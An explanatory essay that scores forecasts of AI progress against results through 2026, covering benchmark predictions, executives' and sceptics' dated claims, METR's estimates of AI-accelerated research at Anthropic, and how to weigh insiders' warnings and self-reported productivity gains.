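Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to predict the year's AI progress. The 421 participants were mostly junior AI professionals. They expected much faster progress than the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed, with half expecting human-level machines by 2030. Epoch AI compared the participants' median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
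|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
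| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Participants' forecasts were about right on benchmarks overall, much too low on revenue and too high on public attention. Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure based on OpenAI's sales in August 2024. By December the three companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that in a year, as the more ambitious participants predicted, would have given only about $19 billion.

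Some participants who overestimated public attention had expected AI to soon disrupt the job market and make voters worry, while others had expected concern about AI safety to spread. By the end of 2025, neither had happened on the scale they expected. Public attention to AI's dangers did surge in September 2026, so participants who expected this too early may have been right that attention would grow.

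Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during the year: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but participants predicted risk ratings less accurately than test scores.

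### Dated predictions by builders and sceptics

Executives and their critics seldom give probabilities, so most of their predictions have no Brier score. Many of them do give dates.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, roughly right at Anthropic |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | Systems that reach new insights | 2026 | Right |
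| Sam Altman, October 2025 | An automated research assistant at the level of an intern | September 2026 | Probably right, on OpenAI's own evidence |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | A true automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, March 2024 | No GPT-5, or a disappointing one, and no cure for models' false statements | End of 2024 | Right |
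| Gary Marcus, December 2024 | AI can't do eight of ten hard tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Bryan Caplan, January 2023 | No AI earns an A on five of his six economics exams | January 2029 | GPT-4 earned an A on one exam within months |
| Yann LeCun, January 2025 | Nobody sensible builds AI systems around today's kind of language model | January 2030 | Not yet due |

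Whether Amodei's prediction came true depends on whose code is counted. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In October 2025 he said the 90% prediction had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. That autumn, AI wrote about half of the code at Google, which also uses AI heavily. Had he meant an 80% chance, his Brier score would be 0.04 for Anthropic and 0.64 for the whole industry, which most listeners would have assumed he was talking about.

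Altman described the research intern as a goal that OpenAI might miss completely. OpenAI said that by September 2026 its agents were doing more work than its staff, but it had never set a public test for what an intern must be able to do. His prediction about new insights was vaguer but easier to judge, because almost anyone would count the Navier–Stokes proof as one. OpenAI's own researchers hadn't expected that proof. Noam Brown, one of those researchers, said of the six Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

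The two to three years covered by Amodei's 2023 warning to the US Senate about biological attacks have also passed. OpenAI's higher rating in 2025 supports his forecast about capability, since it covers models that could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. No wave of attacks followed, but Amodei had described only what might become possible.

Marcus correctly predicted that GPT-5 would not arrive in 2024, and his other predictions for that year held up fairly well, although OpenAI's first reasoning models that autumn were a bigger advance than he had allowed for. His best-known mistake came in September 2024, when he accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day prove the Riemann hypothesis. That was a poor judgment, but it had no date, so under the rule applied to executives it can't be scored as a forecast. Neither can LeCun's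 frequent remark that language models are a dead end. Marcus's bet for 2027 is a much better test. One of its ten tasks, turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check, already looks within reach, since OpenAI's system took only 17 hours to do this for its Navier–Stokes proof.

The table isn't a fair sample of forecasts by either builders or sceptics. It leaves out hundreds of interviews, and journalists remember bold predictions better than dull ones, so counting rows won't reliably show which group forecast more accurately.

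### *AI 2027* at the end of 2026

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 is easier to check because it includes numbers. Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025. By the end of the year, models had reached only 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. They passed 65% on OSWorld, but several months late. Progress was slower than the scenario had predicted when Kokotajlo pushed back his own dates that November.

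By late 2026, AI progress had caught up with the *AI 2027* scenario on the measure that matters most to it, how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had imagined AI making a leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, with larger gains in 2027. METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts several months ahead of the scenario. METR's uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could also be roughly on schedule or behind. METR also measured overall progress, while the scenario's figure covers only algorithms.

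AI 2027 predicts fully automated AI research and then superintelligence in 2027, so its central predictions remain untested. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, have a good but imperfect record on smaller questions. In the AI Digest forecasting exercise, they came 41st and 16th of 413. AI Futures Project reports that RE-Bench was the weakest forecast for both, because they predicted faster progress than models made.

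### Success on tests and effects on work

Forecasters have found it harder to predict how much AI would help people at work than how well it would do on tests. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Machine-learning experts had predicted that the tools would cut the time per task by 38%, and economists 39%, but the programmers took 19% longer with them. They were working on large projects they knew well, where they had little to gain from help. METR has since said that newer tools probably do save such programmers time, so the experts may have been right that AI would speed up the work, but too early.

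One reason for the gap, according to Epoch AI, is that RE-Bench problems are tidy, with quick feedback and one task at a time, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A model can therefore beat the human experts on RE-Bench, as one did in 2025, without being able to replace them. Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate predicted by people with long timelines. The 2025 results mostly fit that description. The large exception is revenue, which was almost twice what even this bullish group had expected.

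In METR's November 2026 tests, models still did poorly at work that depends on judgment. They designed new AI tests for METR, but its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who with a co-author compares AI to earlier technologies such as electricity, said the poor results didn't surprise him. A forecaster who relied only on the Riemann proof or time horizons would therefore probably expect AI to be able to do a researcher's whole job sooner than it will.

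The doubling of progress at Anthropic is the strongest evidence so far that success on tests has led to faster work, though only at a company that builds the models. It is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

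## How far to trust forecasts made by the people building AI

Researchers and executives at companies that train frontier models see new models months before anyone else. Many also own shares whose price depends on what other people expect from AI. Honesty alone doesn't determine how much weight their forecasts deserve, because an honest forecaster can still be wrong. People inside these companies will warn the public of a real danger only if they believe it exists and choose to speak. Money mostly affects what they choose to say, while hiring and colleagues' opinions affect what they believe.

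### What insiders can see

Builders were right before many outsiders about whether AI progress would speed up. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2026 that progress would speed up in the coming years, "contrary to some popular opinion" (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, as Mowshowitz points out. METR then found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

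Outsiders had missed the change partly because they could see only released models. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at those could have argued that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and then returned to its old rate. The unreleased models made that argument very hard to defend.

METR's measurement of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving is rough. Its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's two explanations for the lower figure were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have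 been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

An insider's advantage also shrinks as forecasts look further ahead. Someone who has used a model due out next spring knows a good deal about next year but much less about 2040. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed that AI would get better at coding, then mathematics, then AI research, but their predictions diverged after that. Early access to a model is also little help in judging how quickly hospitals will adopt it or whether governments will intervene.

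### Money, hiring and shared opinions

A company that says human-level AI is close gives investors a reason to pay for expensive data centres. It may also gain from regulation, if it can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. But admitting that its models are dangerous invites restrictions, so the company also has reasons to play down what they can do. The likely direction of bias depends on whether the company is addressing investors, customers or regulators.

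Hiring can skew opinion within an AI company even if everyone is sincere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of engineers expect AGI within five years and are four times as likely as the rest to join an AI company. Half of the company's engineers will then expect AGI within five years, although none of them has learned anything new. Selection also works in the other direction, because people who think the work could kill everyone may refuse to do it or leave.

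Once inside, people influence one another. Every frontier-company interviewee told Field and colleagues that they regularly discussed AI improving itself at work. If n people's errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the opinions of 1,000 employees have a modest correlation of 0.2, they are worth about as much as five independent opinions. Hiring another 10,000 people with the same correlation would barely change this, because the equivalent number of independent opinions can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. A widespread belief inside a company is therefore much weaker evidence than the same belief held by as many independent people.

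### Extinction warnings as marketing

Critics often call AI companies' extinction warnings a form of advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. The timing of a warning can also look suspicious. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it warned in June that AI might soon improve itself.

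Marketing can't explain where the warning that AI could have extremely bad outcomes came from. Published researchers surveyed in 2016 already gave such outcomes a median probability of 5%, and most of them weren't selling chatbots. Marketing also can't easily explain why people such as Yoshua Bengio, who urges staff to leave the companies building AI, give the same warning. It could still explain how often a company repeats the warning, and when. But a company can profit from a warning it believes, and the profit doesn't make the warning false.

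If the warnings were mainly advertising, companies should claim more in public than they believe in private. One case from August 2026 is evidence against this. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

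Anthropic may have had a different reason to prefer the lower number. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", defined partly as a doubling of the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. A company can therefore have a reason to understate acceleration, even though that acceleration would impress its investors.

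Offers to slow down also need careful reading. In its June essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it would be good to have the option of an industrywide pause, and that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune described this as urging an industrywide pause. Nobody could yet verify whether other developers had slowed down, so the offer didn't require Anthropic to do anything at the time. Its six-week training delay in November is better evidence of sincerity, though a small sacrifice can't rule out a commercial motive.

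### A warning as evidence

A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that people are likelier to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader starts with a 10% probability that AI will escape human control within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 9. An executive who is raising money has a 60% chance of warning about this if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The ratio of those chances is 1.5, and multiplying the odds by it raises the reader's probability to about 14%. If the executive would have warned in either case, the ratio would be 1 and the warning would not change the reader's probability.

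Now suppose the company has 5,000 employees. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning if the danger is real, and a 1 in 3,000 chance if it isn't.

| What the reader learns | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The executive warns | 1.5 | 14% |
| One employee, whom the reader picked in advance, resigns and warns | 3 | 25% |
| At least one of the 5,000 resigns and warns | 1.2 | 12% |
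| Exactly five do, independently | 8.7 | 49% |
| Exactly one does | 0.11 | 1% |

The resignation of an employee picked in advance is twice as strong evidence as the executive's warning. But readers usually hear about a resignation only because it happened, and among 5,000 people at least one such resignation is likely even if there is no danger. A single one could even be reassuring, since in this example a real danger would have led about five people to resign. The number of resignations matters more than how dramatic any one of them is, though five friends who persuaded one another to leave would not be five independent resignations.

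A warning is more informative when the person giving it has made a sacrifice that someone who didn't believe the warning would be unlikely to make. Jacob Coxon, for example, gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic, though this is much stronger evidence that he was sincere than that he was right. A current executive has more reason than a former employee to slant the truth, but also sees newer models and more of the company's data. A former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months.

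A reader can also learn from silence. In the example, the executive has a 58% chance of saying nothing. If that happens, the reader's estimate falls from 10% to 7%.

### Revisions that all go one way

The reader's two possible estimates, 14% after a warning and 7% after silence, average out to 10% when weighted by how likely each is. This must hold for anyone who uses evidence consistently:

probability now = average of the possible probabilities later, weighted by how likely each is

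A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month already has a reason to raise it today. Sound forecasters will often revise their estimates, but nobody should be able to use what a forecaster already knows to predict whether the revisions will be up or down on average.

The rule doesn't require equal numbers of moves in each direction. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance may make many small increases, balanced by a small risk of one very large fall. A forecast date should drift later as time passes without the event, if there is no other news. Suppose someone is certain that AGI will arrive between the start of 2027 and the end of 2046, and thinks every moment in that period is equally likely. Their median is the start of 2037. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2032, and they have learned nothing else, their median moves to the middle of 2039.

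Repeated moves towards earlier dates are therefore stronger evidence than they seem, because they go against this drift. They suggest that forecasters had given too little weight to fast progress, or had relied on a trend that had already changed. Cotra put "again" in the title of her post about underestimating AI. She had already set her time-horizon forecast for 2026 above the 2019 to 2025 trend, in case progress was speeding up, but soon thought even that was too low.

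But subtracting a few more years from the latest date would be right only if forecasters were still making the same mistake, and they may have corrected it or overcorrected. Cotra's forecast, for example, turned out about right. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his dates later, and in 2026 he moved them earlier. That is a better sign than moving steadily in one direction, although a short run in one direction can also be luck.

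The revisions that Mowshowitz collected after METR's report also rest largely on the same evidence. Under the formula for shared opinions, five such forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Forecasters also help one another. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a post about the report, Cotra (2026) thanks Greenblatt for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for comments. She works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report.

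### How well people judge their own speedup

People building AI often say that it already makes them much faster, but people are poor at judging how much AI speeds up even their own work. In METR's early 2025 trial, AI tools slowed programmers down, yet the programmers believed the tools had saved them time. On average, they overestimated the effect by 40 percentage points.

That trial had weaknesses too. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large open-ended projects where AI might have helped more. The participant also expected the result to be out of date within three months. When METR repeated the experiment, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks this probably made the measured speedup too low,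 and that developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026. So the 40-point error is good evidence that people misjudge their own speed, but a poor guide to what AI tools can do now.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026, and published the results in May. It tried to ask better questions by separating how much faster people worked from how much more valuable their work had become. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a tenth of the usual time, although it hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the wording of the question.

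Even those lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 40-point error, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also lean towards enthusiasts. The median respondent remembered a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, around the time of the trial in which programmers had lost time without noticing.

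Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the median researcher there said in February that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, and that the average reported gain from Mythos was fourfold. Greenblatt estimated that the true gain from Mythos was about 1.6 times. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier staff survey, cited in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

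A twelvefold personal speedup could still be consistent with model progress that has only doubled. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, gives the overall speedup when a share s of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes k times faster:

overall speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If staff became 12 times faster at everything they do themselves (k = 12), progress would only double if training runs and other waiting had originally taken about 45% of the time (s ≈ 45%). This shows why the polls shouldn't be read as a measure of AI progress, though it doesn't show that they are right.

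Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took the staff's claim more seriously than Anthropic did. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require gains roughly ten times larger than those it observed. Redwood guesses that staff working about five times as fast would be enough to double progress, so a real fourfold gain in the spring would already have been alarming.

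Anthropic's figures for AI's share of its research need similar care. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development. This means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) explain in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic gives many of the other qualifications itself, some in footnotes.

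| Anthropic's figure | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Leaders' estimate of 90% or more also counts scripts and experimental code |
| The typical engineer merges 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 | "Almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain |
| The median of 130 research staff reported about 4 times the output | The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower |
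| Claude made a small model's training code run 52 times faster | The size of the gain depends on how slow the starting code was |
| Claude chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time | The cases were ones where the researcher had gone off course; where the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time |
| Claude led 26% of research and development | People still made the requests and approved the results |

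The last two rows matter most for recursive self-improvement, because people still mostly do the part that involves choosing what to work on. The code figures are harder to interpret. Redwood Research published a guess that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to produce low-value code. But METR (2026) estimated in July that eight times as much code could imply a gain of 2.33 to 2.66 times for each researcher, even if AI helped mostly with low-stakes code. The estimate would be too high if AI's code is just longer, or if staff are producing code that doesn't help their research.

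### The certainty trough

Sociologists have a reason to expect the people who make a technology to be less sure of it than others are. For his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*, Donald MacKenzie studied the engineers, managers and critics of American nuclear missiles. The people who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how many assumptions went into them. People who were committed to the missiles but didn't do this work trusted the figures, while outsiders who preferred another technology, such as bombers, doubted them. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips at the trusting group in the middle.

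O'Donovan and colleagues apply this idea to AI, writing that people closest to a technology are likely to be more uncertain than those one stage removed. They also recommend scepticism about assessments from people with political or financial stakes. In Field's interviews, most researchers at frontier companies thought steady improvement would lead to automated AI research, while academics were more divided. This seems to contradict the claim about uncertainty, which on a simple reading implies that company researchers should be less certain than academics.

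The comparison isn't a proper test because academics who study AI may not belong in the trough. Many have never trained a frontier model and aren't committed to the companies' methods, so they may be closer to MacKenzie's doubting outsiders. Yann LeCun, who is building a rival design, fits that description almost exactly. The trough would instead contain executives, investors and enthusiastic customers, who depend on the technology but don't run the experiments.

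Several chief executives have given dates for human-level AI within a few years, but some people working on AI have expressed more uncertainty about its progress. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote after METR's report that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question, and METR's researchers were uncertain too. One company scientist told Field and colleagues that self-improving AI was like an event horizon that the scientist couldn't see past.

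But a date can sound certain just because a journalist left out the probability, and McCandlish is himself an executive. To test this properly, researchers would need to ask people in each group for a full range of dates and compare the widths of the ranges. Most surveys compare how early the dates are, which doesn't measure certainty, since someone can be very sure that AGI is far away. Until then, the trough is a good reason to seek out the people who do the measuring, but a weak reason to dismiss everyone else.

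### Checking a builder's forecast

To judge a forecast, a reader first needs to know what would count as success, by when, and with what probability. "AI will do most of our research" could mean that it writes most of the code, finishes most assigned tasks or chooses the questions. The reader can then look for the same person's earlier forecasts, including the ones they no longer mention.

It also helps to look for the version of a claim that would hurt the company most if it were misleading. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Misleading investors can lead to lawsuits, so that statement deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. Even a carefully worded statement can be out of date, though. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

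When a forecast rests on private evidence, readers can ask whether an independent group has examined it, who paid for the work and what the group could publish. METR got free use of Anthropic's models but took no money from the company, and it kept control of its conclusions. But it didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and its readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

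Productivity claims are more useful if they describe valuable work and come from someone other than the person doing it. METR recommends that companies survey managers or productivity researchers rather than individual engineers. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that do research. Outsiders could use those figures to better estimate whether automation would keep accelerating or run into a shortage of computing power.

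Finally, an engineer who has used an unreleased model may be the best available witness to what it can do. But whether society should speed up, slow down or stop also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept for the benefits, and an engineer has no special authority to decide that for them.
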